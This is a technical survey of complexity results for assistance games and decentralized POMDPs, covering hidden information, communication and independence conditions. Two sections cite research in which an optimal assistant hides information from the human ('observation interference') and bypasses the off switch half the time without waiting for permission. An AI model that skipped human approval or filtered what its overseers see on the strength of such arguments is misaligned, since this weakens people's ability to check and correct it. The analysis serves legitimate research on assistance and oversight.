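The standard assistance game stays in PSPACE because the human's prescriptions are short enough for a planner to try one at a time. The same method works for a changed game if the number of private facts that each player might need to distinguish stays polynomial in the size of the tables. If that number grows exponentially, the method fails and the problem may be as hard as a general Dec-POMDP.

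The table gives the complexity of finding an optimal policy pair after each change, with a finite horizon and tables written out in full.

| Change to the standard game | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Both players see the state but not each other's actions | PSPACE-complete |
| The preference changes over time and the human sees each change | PSPACE-complete |
| The assistant has a fixed private type | PSPACE-complete |
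| Several humans with private types share one reward | PSPACE-complete |
| The human sees the whole state and everything the assistant observes; the assistant sees only part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| The assistant sees the whole state and everything the human observes; the human sees only part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| The human sees everything the assistant observes, but neither sees the whole state | NEXP-complete |
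| Each player makes private observations of a partly hidden state | NEXP-complete |
| The human sees the whole state but not the assistant's observations | PSPACE-hard and in NEXP; exact class open |

The game in every row is at least PSPACE-hard because it includes the standard game as a special case. For example, a game with hidden actions becomes the standard game if the public state records each player's last action.

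### Hidden actions

If the players cannot see each other's actions (assumption 2), each has a private memory of its own actions. A planner can ignore these memories because there is always an optimal pair of deterministic policies. Under such a pair, the past states determine the assistant's past actions, and the past states together with $\theta$ determine the human's. The human's prescription therefore still depends only on $\theta$, and the problem stays in PSPACE.

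In the kitchen, each cook can subtract their own unit from the tally and work out what the other prepared, so hiding the actions changes nothing. In other games, players can infer less from the state. If nothing recorded which button the human pressed in the lunch game, the assistant could do no better than always order menu $A$, and the best expected reward would fall from 1 to 2/3.

When the state gives only a noisy indication of the human's action, the planner has to keep a weight for each possible preference instead of just ruling some out. When the state moves from $s$ to $s'$, it multiplies the weight of $\theta$ by $T(s' \mid s, \delta(\theta), a_A)$. These weights still fit in polynomial memory. Malik and colleagues' faster update also still works, because the human still knows everything the assistant knows, but its plans branch on the next state instead of the human's action.

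### A preference that changes

Suppose $\theta$ changes between steps (assumption 3), with probabilities that depend only on its current value, and the human sees each new value. Remembering past values of $\theta$ would not help the human, because once the assistant's policy is fixed, the rewards the human can expect depend only on the public history and the current $\theta$. A prescription still needs only one action for each value of $\theta$, so planning stays in PSPACE.

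The assistant can now become less certain again after a signal. If the human opens with a tomato to signal soup, but switches recipes with probability 0.1 after each step, the assistant is only 90 per cent sure of soup at the next step.

Some preferences depend on a longer history. If a person never wants the same dinner three nights in a row, $\theta$ has to include the last two dinners. This is manageable as long as the number of combinations stays small. But if the human cannot see $\theta$, as when people are still finding out what they like, the human's private experiences may accumulate, with consequences that depend on what else each player sees.

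### An assistant with secrets of its own

An assistant may know something fixed that the human does not, such as what the assistant can do. This relaxes assumption 4. The coordinator now gives each player a prescription, one covering the human's possible preferences and the other covering the assistant's possible types. Both prescriptions are short, so the problem stays in PSPACE.

Suppose the assistant in the two-step kitchen cannot handle one ingredient, which is equally likely to be bread or tomatoes, and only the assistant knows which. If it always opens with meat, the pair can make every sandwich. For soup, the human opens with a tomato, which leaves one bread and one tomato to add. The human has to guess which of these the assistant can handle, so the expected reward, averaged over both recipes, is 3/4. The pair does better if the assistant opens with meat when it cannot handle bread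 and with bread when it cannot handle tomatoes. Its first move then reveals which ingredient it can handle while the human's first move reveals the recipe, so the pair always succeeds.

The faster update no longer applies, because the assistant has private information. The human's best action now depends on what every possible type of assistant would do, and each type's best action depends on what the human would do under every preference.

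Even a single simultaneous move becomes hard to plan if the assistant, like the human, has a type (private information). In the standard game, a planner can go through the assistant's actions one by one and find the human's best action for each preference. When both players have types, the game can contain the colouring puzzle from team theory, in which each player's type is a point in a network and each player names a colour. Finding the best pair of rules for that one move is NP-complete.

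### Several humans with one reward

A group of people who all know the same $\theta$ can act as one human with a larger set of actions. If each person knows only their own part of $\theta$, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the size of the group. If each dinner guest has ten possible tastes, six guests have a million combinations and ten guests have ten billion.

Each guest's prescription still has only ten entries, and the planner can add up the rewards for one combination at a time. The problem is therefore in PSPACE when input size is measured by the full tables, but a table with an entry for every combination soon becomes too large to write down. The colouring puzzle also applies to any two guests who know different things, even if the assistant does nothing.

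### Different priors and no agreement

If the human and the assistant have different priors (assumption 5), it is unclear what "optimal" means. A planner who dictates both policies can use its own prior, and its problem is no harder than with a shared prior. If the players each compute the coordinator's belief from their own prior, their plans may be incompatible. If the human is unsure which of several priors the assistant holds, but both agree on the probability of each, then the assistant's prior is another private type.

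Without a prior agreement (assumption 6), either the players have to reach an optimal pair of policies by learning instead of computing it, or the assistant has to respond to whatever the human already does.

### Partially observable assistance games

Relaxing assumption 1 has larger effects. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study a version in which neither player need see the whole state. The partially observable assistance game adds three things to the standard game: a set of observations for the human, another for the assistant, and a function

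$$O(o_H, o_A \mid s', a_H, a_A)$$

that gives the probability of each pair of observations after the players act and the state becomes $s'$. Each player acts on its own observations and actions, and the human still knows $\theta$.

Emmons and colleagues note that these games are computationally equivalent to two-agent Dec-POMDPs. To turn a game into a Dec-POMDP, we treat the world state and $\theta$ together as the hidden state and include $\theta$ in what the human observes. To turn any two-agent Dec-POMDP into a game, we call one agent the human and the other the assistant, let $\Theta$ have a single member, and keep the states, actions, observations and rewards the same. Bernstein and colleagues proved that solving two-agent Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete, so finding an optimal pair of policies for these games is too.

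When a game has only one possible $\theta$, the assistant knows exactly what the human wants, so the hardness does not come from unknown preferences.

An ordinary office can have this structure. An assistant reads a company's server logs while its user attends meetings. Both want a product launch to go well and agree completely on what that means. Each day the assistant sees one of four kinds of log and the user hears one of four kinds of news. After ten days, each has $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible private histories. An error in Monday's log may matter only together with something a customer tells the user on Thursday, so neither can safely forget the early days. A prescription would need an action for each of these histories.

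The office problem becomes easier if old observations stop mattering. If today's log contains everything useful from earlier logs, and today's meeting does the same for earlier meetings, each player has only four private facts to consider. MacDermed and Isbell (2013) apply this idea to agents' beliefs in *Point Based Value Iteration with Optimal Belief Compression for Dec-POMDPs*, showing that a planner can convert the Dec-POMDP into a POMDP if each agent needs only a bounded number of beliefs. The number of actions in the POMDP is exponential in the number of beliefs, like the number of coordinator prescriptions.

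The jump from PSPACE to NEXP also appears in logic. Deciding whether a formula is true is PSPACE-complete for ordinary quantified Boolean formulas but NEXP-complete for dependency quantified Boolean formulas. In the latter, each "there is" variable may depend only on a specified subset of the "for every" variables, much as an agent's action may depend only on what that agent has seen. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (Lee and Jiang, 2019) defines a version of this problem in which chance sets some of the variables, and gives a polynomial-time reduction from Dec-POMDPs to it.

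### When one player sees the whole state

Partial observability does not bring the hardness back when the human sees the whole state and everything the assistant observes, and the assistant sees only part of the state. The hidden part acts like a second preference that changes over time. The human knows its current value, and its earlier values have no further effect on the rewards. A prescription has $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ entries, one action for each combination of state and preference, so planning stays in PSPACE.

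The assistant may instead see more of the state than the human does. Suppose it monitors an entire computer system while the human reads a dashboard that the assistant can also see. Only the human knows $\theta$, and only the assistant knows the state. As long as the players still see each other's actions, the assistant can learn about $\theta$ only from what the human does and from any link between $\theta$ and the starting state. It can therefore forget every state except the first and the current one. Both players' prescriptions are short, and this problem is also in PSPACE. But the faster update fails here, as it does when the assistant has a private type.

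### When the better-informed player has an incomplete view

Suppose the human sees everything the assistant sees and does, and also makes private observations, but does not see the whole state. In the office example, the user might read the logs and attend the meetings, while neither the user nor the assistant knows whether a supplier is about to fail.

*Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing* (Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet, 2020) proves that, in this arrangement, the better-informed agent can act on its belief about the state without remembering how it arrived at that belief. The other agent needs a probability distribution over its partner's possible current beliefs. If the better-informed agent sees the state, as in the standard assistance game, the other agent needs only a belief about the state.

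Using beliefs instead of histories can greatly reduce the number of cases to consider. Say the human runs 20 private tests of whether a server has a permanent fault, and each test is 80 per cent reliable. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible sequences of results, but the human's belief depends only on how many tests were positive, so there are 21 possible beliefs.

Xie and colleagues tested their algorithms on standard Dec-POMDP problems, changed so that one agent could see what the other saw and did. In one problem, two agents must work out which of two doors hides a tiger. Over ten steps, the best expected reward was 37.5 with this sharing and about 15.2 without it. One version of their algorithm found the optimum in 2.3 seconds, while a leading solver took about 66 seconds on the problem without sharing. The 2.3-second result required a memory of the last seven steps. With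 less memory, the algorithm sometimes produced a lower bound on the optimum that was above its upper bound.

*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to chains of command in which each agent sees what its immediate subordinate sees and does. The paper's planner starts at the bottom of the chain and chooses actions for one agent at a time. Because each agent knows everything the agents below it know, the planner can choose its action separately for each history instead of comparing whole policies. The time for one update falls from doubly exponential to linear in the number of nodes in a decision tree.

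That tree can still be enormous. With two agents, two actions, two observations and ten steps, the upper bound on its size is about 4.4 trillion nodes. Faster updates also do not by themselves put a problem in a lower complexity class. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* reduces the complexity of updates from doubly exponential to polynomial for every Dec-POMDP, but it lengthens the horizon, and the general problem remains NEXP-hard.

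### One-sided information can still be NEXP-hard

We can use a new version of the tiling game to show that Xie and colleagues' problem is NEXP-complete, though they do not assign it a complexity class themselves. The original puzzle is to decide whether tiles can fill a huge board with tile-0 in the corner and no forbidden neighbours. We can turn it into the following game.

1. Chance gives the human a demand that the assistant does not see. It may be that a certain square needs a tile, that the corner needs tile-0, or that two neighbouring squares must not hold a certain forbidden pair. The address arrives one binary digit at a time.
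2. The human publicly spells out a tile and the address of a square.
3. The assistant replies "yes" or "no".
4. If the demand involves two squares, the human states which of them it meant.

The human and the assistant earn 1 if the assistant says "yes" to a tile on a square that needs it, or "no" to either half of a forbidden pair. Otherwise they earn 0. They also earn 0 if the human moves out of turn, so the human cannot send extra signals.

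On a two-by-two chequerboard, for instance, the demand might be that the two upper squares are not both white. The human names white for the upper square that is black in the agreed tiling, and the assistant says "no".

The assistant sees only what the human spells out, so its policy is a table with a "yes" or "no" for every tile on every square. If the puzzle has a solution, the assistant can say "yes" to exactly the tiles in that solution, and the human can meet every demand. Conversely, suppose some pair of policies always earns a reward of 1. Then every square has at least one tile marked "yes", and no forbidden pair has both tiles marked "yes". Choosing any "yes" tile for each square, with tile-0 in the corner, solves the puzzle. The best expected reward is therefore 1 if and only if a solution exists.

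The state is too small to hold a whole address, so it keeps only the digit at one randomly chosen position for each square in the demand. Neither player sees the position. The pair earns nothing if the human gets that digit wrong, so only a human who spells the whole address correctly can be sure of earning 1. If the digits arrive least significant first, the neighbour's digit can be computed by carrying, as in the original tiling proof. The number of states is therefore polynomial in the length of the puzzle's description, and the problem is NEXP-hard. It is also in NEXP, like every two-agent Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon.

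This game has only one possible preference, both players see every action, and the assistant has no private information. All the difficulty comes from the human's private observations, which act like a preference with exponentially many values. Replacing histories with beliefs does not help here, because the human's belief about the stored digit depends on every digit of the address.

No published result appears to give the exact complexity class when the human sees the whole state but not the assistant's observations. For example, the assistant might have a blurry camera, so that the human knows what is in front of it but not what it can make out. Xie and colleagues note that if the less-informed agent has private observations, both agents' policies depend on their histories. The argument for short prescriptions then no longer applies, but this does not prove that the problem is NEXP-hard.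 The new tiling game does not prove it either, because a human who saw the state would know which digit was stored and could misspell the others.

### Hiding information to communicate

Private observations also change what an optimal assistant does. Emmons and colleagues say an action interferes with the human's observations if another action would affect the state and reward in the same way but give the human more information.

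In one of their examples, the human wants to install a version of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors, and asks for a list of available versions. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the human's other software. It cannot send a message, but it can remove versions from the list before the human sees it. The pair earns 1 if the human installs a compatible version and 0 otherwise.

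Suppose the list has three versions, and exactly one, equally likely to be any of them, is compatible. If the assistant always shows the full list, the human learns nothing about compatibility and has to guess, so the expected reward is 1/3. If the assistant removes the two incompatible versions, the human installs the one that remains and the reward is 1. Every optimal pair therefore involves hiding something. The human does not need to know the convention, because choosing from the visible versions is enough.

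A human who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, accounting for what the human can infer from knowing the policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without this second kind of interference. They also prove that if the assistant has no private information, there is an optimal pair in which it never takes an interfering action.

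Hiding things has a drawback when the human also has useful private information. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice between five products, each with one quality that the human could see and another that the assistant might see. The assistant could influence the choice only by hiding products, which also hid the qualities that the human would otherwise have seen. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the average reward. When it had more private information, it gained more by hiding some of the products.

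The assistant may also interfere to learn what the human prefers. In another example, a human chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant must later choose between a machine built for graphics processing and one built for ordinary processing. If both computers on offer are the ordinary kind, a human who simply picks the better one reveals nothing that helps with the later choice. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, it finds out which kind the human prefers. The human could instead signal this preference through an agreed code, but would then sometimes have to pick the worse computer.

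A third reason is human error. Suppose one of two command options is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. From a full manual, the human learns which option is better and by how much, but from a short summary, only which is better. A Boltzmann-rational human with $\beta = 1$ earns about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The manual leads to a lower average because it makes the human much less likely to choose correctly when the better option is worth 1, and only slightly more likely to when it is worth 7.

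### When an assistant should not wait for permission

Private information can also give an assistant a reason to act without asking. In the original off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), an assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide. Waiting is always optimal because the human knows everything the assistant knows and makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) lets each player see something the other does not.

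In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code earns 0, and running it earns:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

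If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. Running the code earns an average of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the human lets it run only on version 2.0, and the expected reward is 1.

The optimal assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. Its waiting then tells the human that the code is modern, and the human allows it only on version 2.0. The expected reward rises to

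$$\frac{3 - 1 + 0 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}.$$

So the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational. A single person who knew both facts would earn 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the human's observations make the assistant's redundant, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait for the human's permission. If the assistant's observations make the human's redundant, the assistant never needs to wait. Between these extremes, they construct games in which giving the human more information, or the assistant less, makes the optimal assistant wait less often. Extra information never lowers the best expected reward, so a designer may have to trade off reward against how often the assistant waits.

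## Does communication make the problem tractable again?

If two agents can tell each other everything instantly and with no loss of reward, each can report its latest observation before either acts. All their information is then common, and a prescription is just an action. David Pynadath and Milind Tambe showed in 2002 that the Dec-POMDP then becomes a POMDP, and planning goes from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. If the combined observations also identify the state, the problem becomes an MDP.

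In a standard assistance game, a single message stating the human's preference $\theta$ is enough to make the problem tractable. Both players already see the world state, so after the message the planner only has to solve one MDP for each possible preference. With ten possible preferences, the message takes four bits.

The message has to arrive early, though. Suppose the human sends it along with the first action, and it reaches the assistant before the second. The planner works out $V_2(s', \theta)$, the most the pair can earn from the second step onwards once both know $\theta$, and then picks the assistant's first action to maximise

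$$\sum_\theta p(\theta) \max_{a_H} \Big[ R(s, a_H, a_A; \theta) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_A)\, V_2(s', \theta) \Big].$$

This takes polynomial time. If the message arrives one step later, the problem is NP-hard, because the lunch game can be played before it arrives. The human presses a button, the assistant orders a menu, and the message communicates $\theta$ only after lunch.

### Why people often cannot state their preferences

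To state $\theta$, a person has to specify a complete reward function. Even in the small kitchen, this function has 1,024 entries, one for each combination of tally and actions. Choosing between "sandwich" and "soup" is easy only because the designer has already written out the reward function for each.

The length of the message is rarely the obstacle. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, but about 1,330 bits would be enough to pick out one of $10^{400}$. A player who can see the plan of the house could send that much, given a suitable code, but someone with only a vague idea of the house they want could not. And if people discover what they like only by trying it, they don't know $\theta$ themselves, so they can't communicate it through any channel.

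Letting the human state $\theta$ also changes the assistant's behaviour. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human can communicate all of their private information, the assistant no longer has an incentive to interfere with what the human sees in order to learn their preferences.

### Messages that cost something

Goldman and Zilberstein find that communication does not lower the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they consider. They prove that agents who can send messages need no special code, because exchanging their observations is enough for optimal control. They also point out that sending a message can use bandwidth, reveal information to competitors, or take effort to work out.

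The tiling game shows why. It has no positive rewards, and the hard question is whether the agents can achieve an expected total of exactly 0. If messages carried no penalty, the agents could tell each other their squares and name any two tiles that fit, even if no full tiling existed. If messages carry any penalty, however small, agents who ever send one have an expected total below 0. They can therefore reach 0 only by staying silent, which works only if the puzzle has a solution, so finding the exact optimum is still NEXP-hard. Getting close to the optimum may be easy. If exchanging squares carries a total penalty of 0.001, agents who always do so lose little more than that, as long as some pair of tiles fits.

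Costs also make it harder to decide when to speak. In the one-step channel problem, where each agent has a message with probability 0.8 and only one message can get through, Alice and Bob earn at most 0.8 without talking. If Alice always tells Bob whether she has a message, they earn 0.96, so the report is worth sending if it costs less than 0.16. Alice could instead report only when she has nothing to send, so that Bob knows to wait when she is silent. She would then report only a fifth of the time. With a cost of $c$ per report, they would earn $0.96 - 0.2c$, which beats 0.8 for any $c$ below 0.8. The planner therefore has to choose what silence means as well as what the reports mean.

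Goldman and Zilberstein approximate the full problem instead of solving it. The designer chooses a rule for splitting the joint task into temporary tasks for single agents. The agents work separately until their communication policy requires them to pool what they know, and then they get new tasks under the same rule. Two polynomial-time algorithms, one of them deliberately short-sighted, compute when the agents should communicate.

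### Channels that are too narrow

A free channel may carry too few messages to distinguish every preference. If the human can use it only once, the planner has to decide which preferences share a message, and this is the NP-hard problem of the lunch game. With one bit per step, the human can identify one of 1,000 preferences in ten steps, but the assistant has to act in the meantime, so the order of the bits matters.

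The problem is worse when new observations keep arriving. Suppose that at each step the assistant sees one of 16 readings, which is four bits, and can send the human one bit. After ten steps it has received 40 bits and sent 10. On average, $2^{30}$, or about a billion, histories of readings fit the messages it has sent, and a prescription would need an action for each of them.

### Messages that arrive late

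If every observation becomes common information after $d$ steps, each agent's private information consists of its last $d$ observations. Its own recent actions add nothing, because they follow from those observations and the coordinator's prescriptions. An agent with $|O|$ possible observations and $|A|$ actions therefore has

$$|O|^d \text{ private facts and } |A|^{|O|^d} \text{ prescriptions.}$$

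In the office example, the user and the assistant each make one of four possible observations each day. Suppose each can take one of two actions, such as going ahead with the launch or waiting.

| Delay in days | Private facts per player | Prescriptions per player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | about $10^{315{,}653}$ |

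For any fixed delay, the number of private facts is polynomial in the size of the tables, so the problem is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, because it includes POMDPs as a special case. If the delay is as long as the game, messages arrive too late to affect any action, and the problem is NEXP-complete again.

Bernstein and colleagues describe two older algorithms that rely on sharing. Hsu and Marcus published one in 1982 for agents who share state information at every step with a one-step delay. If the agents' combined observations identify the state, the coordinator always knows the previous state and actions. With 64 states and four actions for each of two agents, it has to plan for only 1,024 situations at each step. In each situation, it must still choose how each agent will respond to its latest private observation. This is a static team problem, which is quick to solve when there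 are few possible observations but NP-hard in general.

The other algorithm, by Ooi and colleagues (1996), is for agents who share state information every $K$ steps. The number of states in its dynamic programme grows doubly exponentially with $K$, because the agents don't communicate between exchanges and the number of possible plans grows as it does in a general Dec-POMDP. Arabneydi and Mahajan include both delayed and periodic sharing among the information structures that suit the coordinator's method, though the amount of computation it takes depends on the interval.

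### When an agent can forget old observations

Agents who share everything may still face a POMDP that is hard to solve, even approximately. For POMDPs in general, computing the best value to within a constant error is PSPACE-hard. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) found that approximate planning is much easier if every observation gives at least some information about the state.

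They call a POMDP $\gamma$-observable if, for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ about the state,

$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1,$$

where $\mathbb{O}^\top b$ gives the probability of each observation under belief $b$, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Beliefs that are far apart must therefore predict clearly different observations. For example, a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise gives $\gamma = 1/2$. The condition does not restrict how actions change the state.

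Even if the observations can be used to tell any two states apart, $\gamma$ can be zero. Suppose a monitor reports each day on either a server or a database, chosen at random. Any two of the four possible states lead to different reports at least some of the time. But consider two beliefs about the machines. The first gives equal probability to both working and both being down. The second gives equal probability to only the server working and only the database working. These beliefs have no state in common, yet they predict the same reports, so $\gamma = 0$.

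Observability allows a planner to forget the distant past. Imagine two observers who watch the same events, one starting with the correct belief and the other treating all $S$ states as equally likely. Golowich and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps the expected distance between their beliefs is at most

$$(1 - \gamma^4)^t\, S.$$

With $\gamma = 1/2$ and 64 states, the distance is below 0.01 after 136 steps, however long the game has already lasted. The planner can therefore keep only a window of recent actions and observations, and start from the uniform belief each time. With $A$ actions, $O$ observations and a horizon of $H$, it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in time

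$$H\,(OA)^{C \log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for some constant $C$. This is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem. For an input of size 1,000, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. The guarantee is still mainly of theoretical interest. With 64 observations and four actions, there are about $10^{327}$ possible windows of 136 steps.

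*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition. A POMDP is $\rho$-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is. The monitor above is 1/2-decodable, because someone who hears about one machine can guess the condition of the other. A linear programme finds the best $\rho$ in polynomial time, whereas computing the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard.

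Their planner adds a guess to every observation. If a guess were known to be right, the planner could ignore everything before it. This is never certain, but over enough steps at least one guess is almost certainly right. The planner therefore stores the recent history and approximate probabilities of when the last reliable guess occurred. With $\rho = 1/2$ and 100 steps that each give a reward of at most 1, it needs the last 43 steps to get within 1 of the best total reward. The running time is again quasi-polynomial for any fixed $\rho$.

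A standard assistance game doesn't give the assistant the observations that Golowich and colleagues require, because two hidden states that differ only in $\theta$ look identical to it. The assistant learns about $\theta$ from what the human does. Communication can provide the required observations. If the human also names a recipe at every step, and the assistant hears the right one three times out of four, the assistant's problem becomes 1/2-observable. There must be at least as many possible remarks as preferences, because a POMDP with more states than observations is never observable.

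### Sharing combined with informative observations

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, extend this approach to several agents. They require observability only of the agents' combined observations, which is weaker than requiring it of each agent's own. They also show that if either information sharing or observability is missing, it is PSPACE-hard to find even an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone.

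Their algorithm keeps a window of recent common information and works backwards through the prescriptions. It also needs strategy-independent beliefs, meaning that what the common information implies about the state and the agents' private information must not depend on the policies the agents have been following. This rules out signalling through actions. The standard assistance game satisfies joint observability, because the human sees the state and knows $\theta$. But it does not have strategy-independent beliefs, because what the robot can infer about $\theta$ when the human starts with a tomato depends on the human's policy. The human would have to state $\theta$ before the method could apply.

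Liu and Zhang compute an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time for several patterns of information sharing, including sharing with a one-step delay. But in a team, an equilibrium can be as poor as the kitchen plan that earns only 1/2. To find an optimal plan, the algorithm has to choose the best pair of prescriptions at every step, which is NP-hard without further assumptions.

Suppose the user in the office has stated $\theta$ and sees the logs immediately, while the user's news reaches the assistant a day later. Both know all past actions. The assistant then has no private information, so the planner can go through the assistant's actions and find the user's best action for each kind of news. This gives a near-optimal pair in quasi-polynomial time if the combined observations are informative enough. If the logs also arrive a day late, both players have private information, and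 Liu and Zhang need to assume that the task splits into separate parts for each agent.

### Planning what to share

The agents may also have to decide for themselves what to share. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, study agents who share some information automatically and can pay to share more. Their quasi-polynomial result rests on six main assumptions:

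1. The agents' combined observations are $\gamma$-observable.
2. The automatic sharing gives a quasi-classical, or partially nested, information structure.
3. Agents decide what to share using only common information.
4. If an action cannot affect the state, no agent's later information includes it.
5. For each agent, the other agents' combined observations have different distributions under any two different beliefs about the state.
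6. A planner can find the best prescriptions for a single step in polynomial time.

Near-optimal planning is PSPACE-hard without a quasi-classical structure, even if the agents can share more information at a penalty, because a large enough penalty stops them from sharing it. It is also PSPACE-hard without the fifth assumption. Finding an optimal plan is NP-hard if agents can use private information to decide what to share, or can share actions that have no effect on the state.

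Under the third assumption, Alice can no longer speak only when she has nothing to send, so she must either always report or never report. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the penalty for it is below 0.16, rather than 0.8. This restriction sacrifices some reward so that the planner doesn't have to work out what silence means.

With two players, the fifth assumption requires each player's own observations to distinguish any two beliefs. A standard assistance game with more than one possible $\theta$ violates this assumption because the assistant's observations do not depend directly on $\theta$. The result therefore covers teams that decide when to share what they see, but not a human who has to convey a private preference through actions.

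Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm on two small problems in which agents automatically share everything after one step. Sharing anything extra could carry a penalty, which was subtracted from the reward. In the problem with two doors and a tiger, the average total reward over ten steps was 3.31 without extra sharing, 3.37 with a penalty of 0.1 per item, 3.69 with a penalty of 0.01, and 3.87 with complete sharing and no penalty. On a small grid, however, the total was 0.73 without extra sharing, 1.03 with a penalty of 0.01, and only 0.15 with complete sharing and no penalty. Extra information without a penalty cannot lower the best possible total, so the learning algorithm must have found a poor policy in that case.

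### Lower bounds that have lost their support

Golowich and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could be much faster than theirs. They proved that near-optimal planning in $\gamma$-observable POMDPs cannot take time

$$(SAHO)^{o(\log(SAHO/\varepsilon)/\gamma)}$$

if the exponential time hypothesis is true. Here the little $o$ stands for anything that grows more slowly than the expression in brackets. Under the same hypothesis, they showed that near-optimal planning can take almost exponential time if observations only have to tell pairs of states apart. Dobson and colleagues repeated the first bound for decodable POMDPs in November 2026, but OpenAI had refuted the hypothesis in October. Neither bound has any support now.

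As with maximum coverage, losing these bounds does not by itself give a faster algorithm. But here we cannot easily replace the hypothesis with the assumption that P differs from NP. If near-optimal planning in $\gamma$-observable POMDPs were NP-hard for some fixed $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, the existing algorithm would solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do. A polynomial-time algorithm for observable POMDPs is therefore an open possibility.

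The NP-, PSPACE- and NEXP-hardness results are unaffected, because their proofs do not use the exponential time hypothesis.

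## Do limits on how the two agents' tasks interact help?

Planning for two agents can also be easier when their tasks barely interact. Suppose a human writes a report while an assistant builds the spreadsheet that goes with it. Each works only on their own file, doesn't know how far the other has got, and can't disturb the other's work. A client judges both files together at the end.

Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, classify problems of this kind. They split the world state into two local states, $s = (s_1, s_2)$, here the conditions of the two files. Their classification uses three of the properties below. Allen and Zilberstein also study reward independence.

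- Transition independence: each agent's next local state depends only on its present local state and its own action, so the probability of moving to $(s_1', s_2')$ is $P_1(s_1' \mid s_1, a_1) \cdot P_2(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)$.
- Observation independence: what an agent observes depends only on its own action and its own local state before and after it.
- Reward independence: each agent has a local reward for its own state and action, and the team does better whenever either agent does better locally. The usual example is a sum of two local rewards.
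- Goal-oriented behaviour: every action has a cost, and the only other reward comes at the last step, if the pair has reached one of a set of goal states.

The two files satisfy the first two conditions but not the third, because the client judges them together. If all three kinds of independence hold and each agent sees its own local state, the problem splits into two MDPs, which are easy to solve. The table gives the complexity classes for a finite horizon.

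| Conditions | Complexity |
|---|---|
| None, or goal-oriented behaviour alone | NEXP-complete |
| Independent transitions and observations; combined observations identify the state | NP-complete |
| As in the previous row, plus goal-oriented behaviour, equal action costs and a single goal state | P-complete |
| The same with several goal states, if neither agent ever gains by switching goals | P-complete |
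| Independent transitions and observations; combined observations do not identify the state | Left open in 2004; PSPACE-complete by the argument below |

### Why independence brings the problem down to NP

If the combined observations identify the state and both kinds of independence hold, each agent always knows its own local state. If the human's observations left any doubt about the report, the assistant's observations could not resolve it, because they do not depend on the report.

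Now fix the assistant's policy. Let $q_t(s_2, a_2)$ be the probability that the assistant is in local state $s_2$ and takes action $a_2$ at step $t$. Nothing the human does can change this probability, and nothing the human sees bears on it. The human therefore faces an ordinary MDP with the reward

$$\bar R_t(s_1, a_1) = \sum_{s_2, a_2} q_t(s_2, a_2)\, R(s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2).$$

In an MDP, the best action depends only on the current state and the step. The same argument applies to the assistant, so some optimal pair of policies consists of two tables, each with one entry for each combination of local state and step. If each file can be in 20 conditions and the work takes ten steps, each table has 200 entries. A policy that depended on the whole history would need $20^9$ (512 billion) entries for the last step alone.

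An algorithm can check a pair of short tables in polynomial time by computing the probability of each local state at each step and adding up the expected rewards, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because it includes the colouring puzzle from team theory, in which each agent lands on a random point in a network and names a colour. Garrido-Merchán still lists this class as NP-complete in 2026.

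Goldman and Zilberstein exclude features that both agents can see but neither controls, such as the weather. Such features can make an agent's past observations useful again. For example, if the human rewrites the report after certain news, an assistant that remembers Monday's news can tell whether the report was rewritten, even though its own spreadsheet does not show this.

They also left open the case where agents cannot see their own local states exactly, and conjectured that an agent then needs its whole sequence of observations. A short argument shows that the problem is only PSPACE-complete, even though the policies may be enormous. The two agents' runs are statistically independent, so each policy affects the expected reward only through a table of probabilities like $q_t$, which stays short.

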